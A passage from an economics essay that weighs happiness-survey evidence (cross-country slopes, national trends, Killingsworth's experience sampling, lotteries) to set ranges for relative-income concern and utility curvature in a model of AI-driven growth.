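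Reported incomes include temporary differences, such as a bad month or a recent bonus. If satisfaction depends on lasting income, these differences flatten the slope within countries. They barely affect the slope between countries, because national incomes change slowly (the correlation between log income per person in 1980 and in 2006 is 0.93). An α estimated from the measured slopes would then be too low.

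Sacks and colleagues assume that half of the variation in reported income is lasting, and that people value a temporary dollar at about 10 cents of lasting income. A one-dollar difference in reported income is then worth 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.55 lasting dollars, so they divide the measured slope by 0.55. This correction has the same form as the earlier one for random error, in which the apparent α is 1 − (1 − α)/r. With r at 0.55, a true α of 0.45 would look like zero.

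Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers (2012) report in *The New Stylized Facts about Income and Subjective Well-Being* that the slopes within and between countries were both 0.34 in Gallup's 2010 data. They take the match as a sign that absolute income dominates. Dividing the within-country slope by 0.55, as they did two years earlier, would raise it to 0.62 and α to 0.45.

The adjustment is rough because it relies on American estimates of how much income is temporary, which range from half to three-fifths. At three-fifths, α in the Gallup data rises from 0.10 to 0.25. But many people spend a temporary dollar much as they would a lasting one. Stevenson and Wolfers calculate that if half of all income goes to such people, the slope needs to rise by only about 30 percent, which leaves the Gallup α negative.

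Sacks and colleagues also tried to isolate lasting income by using only the part of income that education predicts. This gives an α of 0.16 in the Gallup data, −0.40 in the World Values Survey and 0.41 in the Pew survey. Education probably improves people's lives in ways besides raising their income, which would make the within-country slope too steep and these values too high.

Stevenson and Wolfers suggest, as a plausible illustration, that the true slope is 0.45 within countries and 0.36 between them, which would put α at 0.2. They say their evidence is also consistent with an α of zero.

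### What else differs between countries

Rich countries also tend to have better health and more competent governments. If these improve people's lives independently of income, the slope between countries overstates the effect of income, and the estimate of α is too low. If a quarter of Gallup's between-country slope came from such advantages, the adjusted α would be 0.33 instead of 0.10.

Whether to subtract them depends on what α is used for. Better hospitals paid for by higher income are part of the benefit of growth, but an honest civil service that existed before the growth is not. Longer lives are a special case because Jones's model counts them separately.

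Other biases make α too high. Cheerful people may earn more because they are cheerful, which steepens the slope within countries. Asking people about their life as a whole may also make them think about their position relative to others, and so give income more weight in their answers than it has in daily life. Daniel Kahneman and several co-authors call this a focusing illusion. We don't know how large any of these biases are, so we can't tell from the table whether α is zero or 0.4.

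The international surveys are more informative about whether α rises with income. If only the absolute benefit of income levels off, as Clark and colleagues assume in their main diagram, the slope between countries should flatten as countries get richer, but it doesn't. Stevenson and Wolfers divided countries at an income of $15,000 per person, the level above which the economist Richard Layard had argued that average happiness no longer depends on income. On average, the slope was about three times as steep among the richer countries, though the difference was significant in only a few surveys. Matthew Killingsworth also found no flattening among high earners in the United States.

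This is some reassurance about applying today's α to a richer future, but it covers only the current range of incomes. An income of $60,000 is four times one of $15,000, whereas Jones's model with logarithmic utility involves a 55-fold increase.

### If people compare themselves with the whole world

The test assumes that people compare themselves only with compatriots. Clark and colleagues also write down a version with a second comparison, between a person's country and the rest of the world:

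U = β₁ ln y + β₂ ln(y/y*) + β₃ ln(y*/y_w)

Here y* is average income in the person's country and y_w is average income in the world. Within a country, the slope is still β₁ + β₂. Between countries, it is now β₁ + β₃, because people in a rich country also enjoy being ahead of other countries. The test therefore gives

1 − (β₁ + β₃)/(β₁ + β₂) = (β₂ − β₃)/(β₁ + β₂)

This equals α only if β₃ is zero. If β₃ equals β₂, national income cancels out of the equation and everyone compares themselves with the world average. The two slopes are then identical whatever the true α is.

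Suppose β₁ is 0.10 and the other two coefficients are each 0.30. The slope is then 0.40 both within and between countries, so the test gives an α of zero. But if every country became richer in the same proportion, people would gain only a quarter as much as they would if only their own income rose, so the correct α for worldwide growth is 0.75.

When Gallup asks people to imagine "the best possible life", someone in a poor country might well think of how people live in rich ones. They could do this without envying foreigners day to day, so worldwide comparison is plausible even though few people in the Finnish experiment asked for their rank in their own country.

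Stevenson and Wolfers acknowledge that their comparisons do not address this possibility. They note that the slope between countries was much the same in the 1940s, when people knew far less about life abroad. If people had since come to compare themselves more with people in other countries, the slope should have steepened. But the early surveys included so few countries that a large change could have gone unnoticed.

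### Growth over time

Trends within countries could help settle the question, because worldwide growth raises everyone's comparison income, whoever their reference group is. Comparing a country with itself over time also holds constant its permanent features, such as its language. But a country's income changes much less over a few decades than incomes differ between countries.

The next table shows the slopes over time that Sacks and colleagues estimated in 2010, with standard errors in brackets. They put the within-country slope for lasting income between 0.3 and 0.5. The values of α use the midpoint, 0.40, and the intervals don't include the uncertainty in that slope.

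| Comparison over time | Slope | Implied α | 95% interval for α |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, all waves | 0.505 (0.109) | −0.26 | −0.8 to 0.3 |
| World Values Survey, first and last observation of each country | 0.47 (0.128) | −0.18 | −0.8 to 0.5 |
| The same, without formerly communist countries | 0.35 (0.163) | 0.13 | −0.7 to 0.9 |
| First and last observations, without Russia, Hungary, Slovenia and Korea | 0.26 (0.15) | 0.35 | −0.4 to 1.1 |
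| Eurobarometer, all years | 0.17 (0.074) | 0.58 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Eurobarometer, averages over decades | 0.278 (0.164) | 0.31 | −0.5 to 1.1 |

In these data, satisfaction tends to rise faster in countries that grow faster. Data from the World Values Survey suggest a low α, while those from the Eurobarometer, which has surveyed members of the European Union since 1973, suggest a moderate one. But the estimates over longer periods are imprecise, and the lowest values of α depend on a few countries with exceptional booms or slumps.

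Sacks and colleagues found a positive slope even without the formerly communist countries, so Easterlin and Onnicha Sawangfa had overstated the case in arguing that the whole relationship came from the collapse and recovery of those economies. Excluding these countries does lower the slope from 0.47 to 0.35, and the interval for α then covers most proposed values.

Short-run growth also seems to matter more than long-run growth. When Sacks and colleagues compared waves of the World Values Survey about five years apart, a 100 percent rise in income was associated with gains in satisfaction of 0.71, 0.60 and 0.51 standard deviations. Between waves 10 to 20 years apart, the gains were 0.42, 0.29 and 0.23. The long-run estimates are lower partly because they use percentage growth instead of logarithms. Korea's income rose by 215 percent over the longest period, but the logarithm of its income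 rose by only 1.15. The rest of the drop is consistent with Easterlin's view that recessions and recoveries affect happiness in ways that lasting growth does not. In a recession, some people lose their jobs and others fear losing theirs, so satisfaction falls by more than it would from the loss of income alone.

Like the comparisons between countries, these regressions cannot show whether people compare their incomes with the world's. The World Values Survey changed the order of its questions. In the two later waves, people rated their finances just before they rated their lives, and they usually rated their finances about a point lower. Sacks and colleagues therefore removed any change in satisfaction common to all countries in a wave. That was sensible, but it also removed the effect of worldwide growth. If people compare themselves with the world, the slope over time in these regressions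 is β₁ + β₃, just as it is between countries. Only the overall trend in a long series can reveal a worldwide comparison.

The European trend gives some support to the view that growth makes people happier. Clark and colleagues looked at five countries from 1973 to 2004 and saw a clear rise in satisfaction only in Italy. Stevenson and Wolfers looked at all nine countries that the Eurobarometer has covered since 1973, with data through 2007, and found that satisfaction rose with income in all but Belgium. The average slope was about 0.25. The rise is hard to see in the published average for the European Union because poorer and less satisfied countries kept joining. After correcting for that, Stevenson and Wolfers found that satisfaction rose by 0.006 standard deviations a year while log income rose by 0.020, a slope of 0.3. If the own-income slope is 0.40, α is 0.25. If the own-income slope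 were 0.3, α would be zero, and if it were 0.5, α would be 0.4.

Japan's long flat line in average happiness combines answers to several different survey questions. Until 1963, the most favourable answer in the government's survey was "generally satisfied, though not 'innumerably' so". In 1964 the top answer became "completely satisfied", and the share of people choosing the top answer fell from 18.3 to 4.4 percent. The question changed from life at home to life in general in 1970, and the survey changed again in 1992.

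Stevenson and Wolfers had the questionnaires translated and allowed for a jump in satisfaction each time the questionnaire changed. They then found a slope of 0.24 when they controlled for unemployment and 0.16 when they did not, which imply an α of 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. In the regression with unemployment, all three jumps are downwards, and the estimated underlying rise in satisfaction depends on how large those drops are estimated to be. The Japanese series is therefore no longer good evidence for an α of 1, but it is only weak evidence for any particular lower value.

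### The United States

The American question did not change in this way. Since 1972, the General Social Survey has asked people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. By 2006, income per person had risen by 93 percent, or 0.66 in logarithms. If happiness rises by 0.40 standard deviations for each unit of log income, and people don't compare their incomes with others', it should have risen by 0.26 standard deviations. After correcting for changes in the order of questions, Stevenson and Wolfers found that happiness had fallen by 0.035 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 0.09 to a rise of 0.02.

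Taken at face value, this implies an α of about 1.1, and at least 0.9. Stevenson and Wolfers agree that the data clearly reject the rise in happiness that their other estimates predict. In 2012 Sacks and colleagues still called the country a "paradoxical counter-example".

Their best explanation is rising inequality. Between 1972 and 2005, average household income grew by 59 percent in the richest fifth of the population but by only 15 to 20 percent in each of the bottom three fifths. Among the people in the General Social Survey, the logarithm of average family income rose by 0.32, and the mean log deviation, a measure of inequality, rose by 0.15. The average of log income, which should determine average happiness if nobody compares incomes, therefore rose by only 0.17. The expected gain in happiness shrinks from 0.26 to 0.07 standard deviations.

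That closes most of the gap, but 0.07 is still above the top of the interval. The averaged equation shows what α would explain the rest. With an own-income slope of 0.40, the expected change in happiness is

0.40 × [(1 − α) × 0.32 − 0.15]

Setting this equal to the observed −0.035 gives an α of 0.80, and the ends of the interval give 0.4 and 1.2. So allowing for inequality makes the American trend compatible with a moderate α, but not with zero. Sacks and colleagues are slightly more optimistic. When they related average happiness in each year directly to respondents' average income, they could not reject either a flat or a positive relationship.

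Happiness rose mildly in the top two fifths of the income distribution and fell in the bottom three. Stevenson and Wolfers present this as part of the case that unequal growth explains why average happiness stayed flat. However, official statistics show that the bottom three fifths also got richer, if slowly, so they should have become a little happier if only absolute income mattered. A decline would be expected if they minded falling behind. The incomes that people reported in the General Social Survey support this reading less well, because they fell in real terms for the poorest fifth.

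Comparison is unlikely to fully explain the trend either. American women's happiness declined over the period, while men's stayed flat. Men and women mostly share household incomes and live in the same neighbourhoods, so neither income nor comparison explains the difference well. If men's flat trend is a better guide to the effect of income, the same calculation gives an α of 0.53. One country's trend can reflect any social change in the same decades, which is why Stevenson and Wolfers treat the United States as an outlier. Setting it aside is awkward here, though, because Jones takes his value of life and his baseline growth rate from the United States.

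### Whether a seven stays a seven

The trends track wellbeing only if people use the happiness scale in the same way over time, and they may not. Someone who called their life a 7 in 1960 might give the same life a 5 today, having seen how much better a life can be. Average answers would then stay flat while wellbeing rose. People surveyed in the same year would share the same standard, so the slope within the country would be unaffected. The slope-ratio test would then give an α near 1 even if nobody cared what others earned.

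A change in how people use the happiness scale affects only their answers, whereas comparison makes a person's life worse when others get richer. This difference matters greatly for a growth model. Luttmer dealt with a similar problem among neighbours by asking about money worries, but that doesn't help with decades of national data.

The gap in average answers between rich and poor countries limits how much such a change can explain. If people everywhere graded their lives against a national standard, those averages would hardly differ, but they differ a lot. To fit the data, the standard would have to rise over time and still be similar across countries, and it would then have the same effect on the data as a worldwide reference group.

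Answers to questions about particular experiences depend less on a standard that can shift. About 80 percent of people in the richest countries told Gallup that they had felt enjoyment for much of the previous day, compared with 65 percent in poor countries, and people in the richest countries were a third less likely to report pain or depression. But Stevenson and Wolfers found that the relationship between income and experiences such as feeling rested or smiling was mostly stronger within countries than between them, which suggests that α is above zero.

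#### Averaging ordinal answers

Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a more basic objection in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Answers such as "pretty happy" are only ordered, so nobody knows whether the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is larger or smaller than the next one, and the ranking of two averages can depend on the sizes of these steps. Researchers often assume that underlying happiness follows a bell curve. Bond and Lang show that unless the curves for two groups have exactly the same spread, a researcher can always stretch the scale so that the group with the lower average comes out ahead. They were able to reverse the standard results for nine well-known findings this way, including the Easterlin paradox.

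The United States shows how this works. Average happiness fell by 0.035 between 1972 and 2006, but the spread of happiness also narrowed. Suppose the variance fell by a tenth. Now stretch the lower part of the scale, replacing each person's happiness X with −e^(−cX), where a larger c gives more weight to differences among unhappy people. If X follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the new average is

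−e^(−cμ + c²σ²/2)

A smaller variance raises this average. With these numbers, American happiness rises instead of falling once c exceeds 0.7. At that value, moving from one standard deviation below the average to the average is worth twice as much as moving from the average to one standard deviation above it, which is not an absurd assumption.

Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020). They show that a finding can be reversed only if the variable affects happy and unhappy people differently, and that most reversals require respondents to use the scale very unevenly. Other evidence suggests that people treat the steps on the scale as roughly equal. In German survey data, Kaiser and Vendrik found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the standard variables they examined.

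Their reply is convincing for large effects within one country, such as the own-income slope. It is less convincing for a trend close to zero, whose sign can change with a mild stretch of the scale. Even if the signs are right, α can change whenever stretching the scale affects one of the two slopes it compares more than the other. Stevenson and Wolfers tried several ways of scoring the answers and found that the resulting national averages were highly correlated, but these were all conventional methods, much milder than the transformations Bond and Lang consider.

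#### Correcting the scale with memories

In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2025), Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik try to measure how people's use of the scale has changed. They use old American surveys that asked people to rate their lives both now and in the past. Each person gave both ratings on the same day, so they presumably used the same standard for both.

Suppose the average rating was 7.0 in both 1995 and 2000, but people surveyed in 2000 rated their lives in 1995 at 6.7. By the standard of 2000, they had gained 0.3 points. The published averages don't show this gain because the standard rose by the same amount. Adding up such gains gives a corrected series. Prati and Senik conclude that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, broadly in line with national income, health and education.

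If Prati and Senik are right, the American trend is no longer evidence for a high α. But their correction depends on memory, which they have also shown to be unreliable. In *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022), they compared how satisfied Europeans remembered being with what the same people had said at the time. On average, people understated their past satisfaction and so overstated their progress. If people reported 7.0 at the time but later remember 6.7, their standards may have risen or their memories may be faulty, and we can't tell which from the two numbers alone.

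Ageing also distorts a series built by adding up remembered gains. Most people earn more at 45 than at 25, so even in a country with no growth, many could truthfully say that their lives had improved. The national average would stay the same because young people on low incomes keep replacing the old. Unless it is corrected for ageing, the series rises even when each generation is no better off than the one before.

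## Wellbeing at high incomes within one country

National trends mix the effect of income with the effects of everything else that changed in the same decades. Comparing people in one country at one time avoids that problem and covers a much wider range of incomes. Researchers have mostly made such comparisons to find out whether money stops improving people's lives above some level of income. Their findings provide a good deal of evidence about the curvature of utility, γ, but almost none about α.

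### The $75,000 plateau

The best-known claim that money stops mattering comes from Kahneman and Deaton (2010), *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, which used more than 450,000 answers to a daily Gallup survey of Americans in 2008 and 2009. Respondents rated their lives on the ladder from 0 to 10 and answered yes or no to whether they had felt various emotions the day before. Kahneman and Deaton averaged the answers about happiness, enjoyment and smiling into a measure of good feelings, and those about worry and sadness into a measure of bad feelings.

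Ladder ratings kept rising with income. People with household incomes of $90,000 to $120,000 rated their lives 0.23 points higher than people on $60,000 to $90,000, and those above $120,000 rated theirs another 0.23 points higher. But good feelings were only about a third of a percentage point more common in the top group than in the group below it, and bad feelings hardly differed. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that above about $75,000, a higher income improves how people rate their lives but not how they feel from day to day.

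This could mean that money beyond $75,000 is mainly a way of keeping score, as Killingsworth (2021) noted in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*. Rich people would then rate their lives highly because they know they are ahead, even though they feel no better. In the Clark equation, a flat line for mood means that β₁ + β₂ is zero, so above the threshold neither buying more nor being ahead would improve anyone's mood. The rising ladder ratings could come from either term, so the survey can't show whether this explanation is right.

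### Reports collected through the day

Matthew Killingsworth, who studies happiness at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that the plateau was real. A yes-or-no question can't record any further improvement once someone has said yes, and in the studies that found a plateau, over 70 percent of answers from even the poorest respondents were already the most positive ones available. Those studies also relied on people's memories of the day before.

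Killingsworth instead used a phone app that prompted 33,391 employed Americans at random moments, typically three times a day. They answered the question "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". This produced 1.7 million reports, and only 5.5 percent were at the top of the scale.

Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income. The slope was 0.109 for household incomes up to $80,000 and 0.110 above that. The difference in happiness between households on $20,000 and $60,000 was therefore about the same as between households on $60,000 and $180,000. Life satisfaction followed the same pattern but correlated more strongly with income (0.17, compared with 0.09 for momentary happiness).

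The participants were volunteers with a median age of 33, and only 36 percent were men. Killingsworth argues that a biased sample would be unlikely to produce such a straight line. That is a good reason to trust the shape of the relationship, but less so the size of the slope. We can also learn little from the line about the very rich, because only 1.2 percent of participants had incomes above $500,000, and Killingsworth pooled them into one group.

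Other studies of daily feelings found weaker effects of income. Killingsworth cites an American survey in which richer people remembered less sadness but no more happiness, and a German one with mixed results. *The marginal utility of income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2006) discusses a study of working women in Columbus, Ohio, who reconstructed the previous day episode by episode. Their happiness was unrelated to their income. These results don't necessarily contradict Killingsworth's, because reliably detecting a correlation of 0.09 takes about 1,000 people, and smaller studies will often miss it.

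*Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* argues that the answer also depends on how researchers analyse income. It gives reasons higher earners might feel worse, such as disappointed expectations and less leisure time among the well educated. Killingsworth likewise found that people with higher incomes felt more pressed for time, though this offset only a small part of the benefit of earning more.

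Some of Killingsworth's other questions bear more directly on comparison. People's sense of control over their lives accounted for 74 percent of the link between income and happiness. Money can give people control by letting them turn down bad options, which would be an absolute benefit. But control may also come from seniority, which not everyone can have. Happiness also rose more steeply with income among people who regarded money as a sign of success in life. This may be because they cared more about status, or simply because they cared more about money.

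### The exception for the least happy

Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to resolve their disagreement, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalysed the phone data. It compared people at the same percentile of happiness within their income group, such as the least happy 15 percent of high earners with the least happy 15 percent of low earners, and not just the average happiness of each group. The slopes below are per unit of log income.

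| Percentile of happiness | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20th | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 25th | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Among the least happy 15 to 20 percent, happiness rises quickly with income up to $100,000 and then barely rises. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that money does not relieve the miseries that remain at that point, such as bereavement and depression. Around the middle of the happiness distribution, happiness rises with income in a roughly straight line, and at the 85th percentile it rises faster above $100,000. The line for average happiness is therefore straight partly because the flattening among the least happy and the steepening among happier people cancel out.

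Kahneman and Deaton found a real pattern, but their questions could only distinguish unhappy people from everyone else. Neither study followed individuals as they got richer, so the table doesn't show that an unhappy person on $100,000 would gain nothing from a raise. People at the 15th percentile of happiness in a richer group may be unhappy for different reasons than those in a poorer group.

The overall relationship between income and happiness is also weak. Median happiness differs by only about five points on a 100-point scale between households earning $15,000 and those earning $250,000. In the Gallup data, a roughly fourfold difference in income had less than a third of the effect of a headache on wellbeing.

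### Wealthy people, and people at work

Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared 33,269 Americans on a wide range of incomes with two groups of wealthy people, one of 2,129 and one of 49 from the *Forbes* list of the richest Americans. The wealthy were significantly happier than people earning over $500,000 a year, and the happiness gap between wealthy and middle-income people was nearly three times the gap between middle- and low-income people. On a seven-point scale, the wealthy averaged between 5.5 and 6 for life satisfaction, compared with about 4.6 for people earning around $100,000, according to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024).

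This makes a plateau at any ordinary income less likely, but it doesn't establish that the wealthy are on the same straight line as everyone else. Killingsworth selected them by wealth instead of income, and if wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, a gap of that size requires a very large difference in income. For example, if middle-income people earned four times as much as low-income people, the wealthy would need 4³ = 64 times a middle income for the gap between them and middle-income people to be three times as large as the gap between middle-income and low-income people. Killingsworth self-published the study instead of publishing it in a journal.

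In a November 2025 paper, Killingsworth divided the reports by what people were doing at the time. Happiness rose steadily with income outside work, but at work it was flat or, for most people, slightly lower at higher pay (Knowledge at Wharton, *More money makes people happier but not at work*). Well-paid jobs may involve longer hours and more stress, which would cancel the benefits of the pay (UNSW BusinessThink, *More money makes people happier, but not at work*).

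If so, the overall slope understates how much the income itself helps people. Growth that raises pay without making jobs harder would be worth more than the difference in wellbeing between high and low earners suggests. This affects the size of the own-income slope, but not how much of it is due to comparison with others.

### Why a straight line fits any α

In all of these studies, the richer person has both more money and a higher position. The logarithmic equation shows why the data can't separate the two:

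U = (β₁ + β₂) ln y − β₂ ln y*

If everyone compares themselves with the national average, the last term is the same for every respondent, so wellbeing is a straight line in ln y with a slope of β₁ + β₂. Killingsworth's slope of 0.11 fits equally well with a β₁ of 0.11 and a β₂ of zero, where nobody compares, or with a β₁ of 0.011 and a β₂ of 0.099, where α is 0.9.

| α | Gap in happiness between people on $60,000 and $180,000 | Gain if everyone's income triples |
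|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| 0.5 | 0.121 | 0.060 |
| 0.9 | 0.121 | 0.012 |

The survey measures the middle column, but a growth model needs the one on the right. Surveying more people or richer people would not solve this problem, and neither does the fact that rich people tend to have rich colleagues and neighbours. If comparison income rises by 5 percent for every 10 percent rise in own income, the slope becomes β₁ + 0.5β₂, but the line is still straight.

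Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* reports Killingsworth's view that the steady rise in wellbeing with income is evidence against the worry that people aren't chasing what really makes them happy, or that the economy isn't delivering what they want. His answer to the first worry holds for any α, because a person who gets richer alone becomes happier. His answer to the second holds only if α is low, because with an α near 1 everyone could be right to chase a higher income and still gain almost nothing when they all succeed.

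The line is more useful for questions about redistribution. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why income inequality in America is hurting collective happiness* applies it to inequality, which is reasonable even if α is high, because moving money from rich people to poor people leaves the average income, and therefore y*, unchanged. Each person then gains or loses according to the full slope.

The data count against the idea that happiness depends only on a person's rank in the national income distribution. If it did, happiness would rise much more slowly near the top, where a raise moves a person past few others, and Killingsworth found no such slowdown. But happiness could still rise without slowing if people care about their rank among colleagues or friends, since rich people's colleagues and friends are often rich too.

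### Lottery wins and cash transfers

The slope may not be causal, because cheerful people may earn more. Layard and colleagues tested this with two surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly. When they looked only at changes in each person's income, the slope on a 0-to-10 scale fell from 0.52 to 0.42 in Germany and from 0.53 to 0.18 in Britain. Part of the drop may be due to personality and part to misreported incomes, since errors make up a larger share of year-to-year changes than of income levels.

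Lotteries offer a cleaner test because they hand out money by chance, but ordinary surveys include few people who have won large sums. *The Happiness of Millionaires*, by Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, discusses a study by Jonathan Gardner and Andrew Oswald that had only 137 lottery winners. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed a much larger group of Swedish lottery players. Large prizes still raised winners' life satisfaction more than a decade later, but had smaller effects on happiness and mental health.

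The Swedish result suggests that money raises life satisfaction and that people don't fully get used to it. Winning the Dutch Postcode Lottery had no clear effect on happiness, but its prizes were smaller. In Kenya, GiveDirectly's transfers raised recipient households' life satisfaction, though these households were so poor that we can infer little from them about high incomes.

None of this evidence separates the effects of absolute and relative income either. Lottery winners are chosen at random, so their happiness can't have caused their higher income. But winning raises both their absolute income and their income relative to everyone else's, so their gain in wellbeing also measures β₁ + β₂.

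### What the line says about curvature

If the happiness scale measures utility, a straight line of happiness against log income means that γ is 1. The slope of the line is income multiplied by marginal utility, and this product is proportional to y^(1−γ), which is constant only when γ is 1.

A quarter of Killingsworth's participants had household incomes below $45,000 and a quarter had more than $137,500, about three times as much. If γ were 2, the slope of 0.109 among lower earners should have fallen to about 0.036 among higher earners, but Killingsworth found 0.110. If γ were 1.2, the slope among higher earners would be about 0.087, which is harder to rule out with data this noisy.

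Layard and colleagues estimated γ directly, using six surveys from the United States, Europe and around the world. They limited the samples to people aged 30 to 55, whose current income is usually close to their long-term income, and controlled for education, marriage and employment. They then repeated the regression with different values of γ to see which fitted best. In their 2006 draft, the best value was 1.3 for the five surveys with reliable income data combined, and ranged from 1.2 to 1.4 in the individual surveys. They clearly rejected a γ of exactly 1 using the combined data, but still call the logarithm a good approximation.

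But people may not use the scale evenly. When volunteers in a psychology experiment rated how long noises lasted from 1 to 7, they squeezed the longer ones together at the top. If people do the same with happiness, a rich person who moves from 8 to 8.5 has gained more than it seems, and γ is lower than the raw answers imply. In the German data, Layard and colleagues found that happier people's answers varied less around the regression's predictions, as one would expect if people compress the top of the scale. Correcting for this reduced γ to about 1.1 or 1.2, and a second method gave 1.2.

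Correcting the scale could also raise γ. Among the least happy 15 percent of Killingsworth's participants, the drop in slope from 1.90 to 0.34 corresponds to a γ of roughly 2.5, although the estimate is imprecise. If each point on the scale matters more to miserable people than to happy ones, γ for the population is higher than the straight line implies. This is a version of Bond and Lang's objection that nobody knows how far apart the steps on the scale are.

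Even so, a γ between 1 and 1.3 is well below the values of 2 and 3 that give Jones's lower figures for acceptable risk. A γ of 1.2 leaves much more room for wellbeing to rise. With v set at 6, the average American is 5 units below the ceiling on wellbeing at γ = 1.2, compared with 1 unit at γ = 2. A 50-fold rise in consumption would add 2.7 units at γ = 1.2 but less than 1 at γ = 2.

Economists usually base higher values of γ on people's choices rather than their happiness. Layard and colleagues report that macroeconomists typically assume a value between 0.5 and 3, and that finance researchers often go higher to explain why shares earn so much more than safe assets. People may refuse a risky investment because they have a high γ or because they hate losing money they already have. That dislike of losses would make γ look higher than it is for deciding how much a permanently larger income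 is worth. Estimates from choices also vary widely.

A planner who wants to respect the risks people would choose to take should estimate γ from their choices. Happiness data are more relevant if the planner wants to make lives go better as people experience them. But those data can't determine v, which Jones's model also needs, because a happiness scale doesn't show which score is as bad as being dead.

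The five-point difference between households on $15,000 and $250,000 is about 1.8 points per unit of log income. If a typical score is 60 out of 100 and being dead is equivalent to a score of 50, a year of life is worth (60 − 50)/1.8, or about 6 years of consumption, much as Jones assumes. If being dead is instead equivalent to a score of zero, a year of life is worth about 33 years of consumption.

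Comparison can also hide the curvature that matters for growth. In the ratio form, the same γ applies whether one person or everyone gets richer, so the survey estimates carry over to growth, but in the additive form they may not. Suppose absolute income has a γ of 2, the comparison term is logarithmic, and comparison makes up 80 percent of the slope at $45,000. The total slope would fall only from 0.109 to about 0.094 by $137,500, because the comparison term doesn't flatten. In survey data, that could easily look like a straight line, even though most of the absolute benefit of extra income would be gone. If people compare themselves only with compatriots, the slopes between countries are better evidence on this point. Those slopes don't flatten as countries get richer, which makes a γ of 2 for absolute income less likely, at least up to the incomes of today's richest countries.

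## From the estimates to a range for the model

A straight line between income and happiness is consistent with any α, so the model's value has to come from studies in which other people's incomes also vary. The table lists the main results, with a range where one method gave several figures.

| Method | Reference group | Implied α | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction, British employees | People with similar jobs and characteristics | 1.8 | Too high, because a question about the job misses most of what pay buys |
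| Life satisfaction, Germans | Same education, age and part of the country | 0.2 to 0.9 | Upper end too high if lasting income matters more than one good year |
| Happiness of American couples, Luttmer | Area of about 150,000 people | 0.76, or 0.45 allowing for prices | Unclear: local prices raise it, missing groups lower it |
| Life ratings, Ifcher and colleagues | ZIP code and metropolitan area | 0.33, or 0.16 with all controls | Too low if the control for rent removes some comparison |
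| Happiness felt the day before, same survey | ZIP code and metropolitan area | About 0.7 | Too high if mood depends little on lasting income |
| Online tax records, Norway | Anyone whose income people can look up | At least 0.17 to 0.22 | Too low, because it is a minimum |
| Cash transfers, Kenya | Same village | Above 1 | Too high, because neighbours felt passed over |
| Choices between societies, five countries | Average in the imagined society | 0.28 to 0.71 | Probably too high, because the question draws attention to the average |
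| Slopes within and between countries | Compatriots | 0.10 to 0.55 | Too low if people compare themselves with the whole world |
| Faster- and slower-growing countries | Compatriots | −0.26 to 0.58 | Too low if short booms drive the result |
| Long trend, nine European countries | Everyone | 0.25 | Unclear |
| Long trend, Japan | Everyone | 0.4 to 0.6 | Unclear, because the questions changed |
| Long trend, United States | Everyone | 0.80, or 0.53 for men | Too high if people now rate the same life more strictly |

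### Why models leave out values above 1

If α were above 1, growth for everyone would make people worse off, so a planner would turn down AI growth even if it were perfectly safe.

Modellers usually exclude such values by assumption. Wendner and Goulder (2008), in *Status Effects, Public Goods Provision, and the Excess Burden*, study taxation when people care about relative consumption. They require α to be at least 0 and below 1, and assume that a rise in consumption shared by everyone leaves people better off. In their model, each person's spending harms others by lowering their relative position, and the tax rate that corrects for this harm equals α. If α is 0.3, the tax should make up 30 percent of the price consumers pay. As α approaches 1, the tax approaches the whole price, and above 1 no tax rate is high enough.

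The high estimates are also fragile, though an assumption isn't evidence against them. Luttmer's simplest regression, which includes only own income and local income, gives coefficients of 0.20 and −0.20, so α is 1. With the full set of controls, α rises to 1.7, and with a better measure of own income it falls to 0.76. The other two estimates above 1 come from a question about jobs and from villages where only some households received money. None of these estimates is good evidence that people would prefer everyone, including themselves, to be poorer.

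### From one reference group to the whole economy

Economic growth raises the incomes of neighbours, colleagues, friends and strangers at the same time, so the α in a growth model has to include every comparison people make. A study of neighbours measures only one of these comparisons, and its estimate may also include local effects unrelated to comparison.

Suppose comparison with neighbours has a weight of 0.15, with colleagues 0.25 and with the national average 0.10. The correct α for general growth is the sum, 0.50. A regression on neighbours' earnings that controls for colleagues' pay would give only 0.15, because it also omits comparison with the national average. If high rents in rich districts raise the estimate by 0.10, the researcher would report 0.25, which is too high for comparison with neighbours but only half the correct α for general growth.

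Adding up estimates for different groups doesn't solve the problem. The groups overlap, since a colleague may live nearby and have the same education, and income in one group partly stands in for income in the others. Luttmer's 0.76 and the better-fitting German estimate of 0.56 would add up to 1.32.

Evidence in which everyone's income changes together deserves most of the weight. Choices between imagined societies qualify if respondents picture their future friends and colleagues earning the average. National trends also qualify, although other changes over the same decades can distort them. Cross-country data capture all income comparisons among compatriots but miss comparisons with people in other countries. That omission matters because AI could make many countries richer at once.

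### A low, a central and a high value

The evidence supports a low value of 0.25, a central value of 0.5 and a high value of 0.75. These are judgements, not the ends of a statistical interval, because the largest uncertainties are about what each method measures. An unrounded central value would be closer to 0.4.

A defender of **0.25** can point to Americans' life ratings, the European trend and the two largest international surveys, which put α at about 0.1. Stevenson and Wolfers also gave, as a plausible illustration, numbers that imply 0.2. But the defender has to argue that choice experiments exaggerate α and that American happiness stagnated mostly for reasons unrelated to income. Both are possible, though several quite different questionnaires would all have to exaggerate α.

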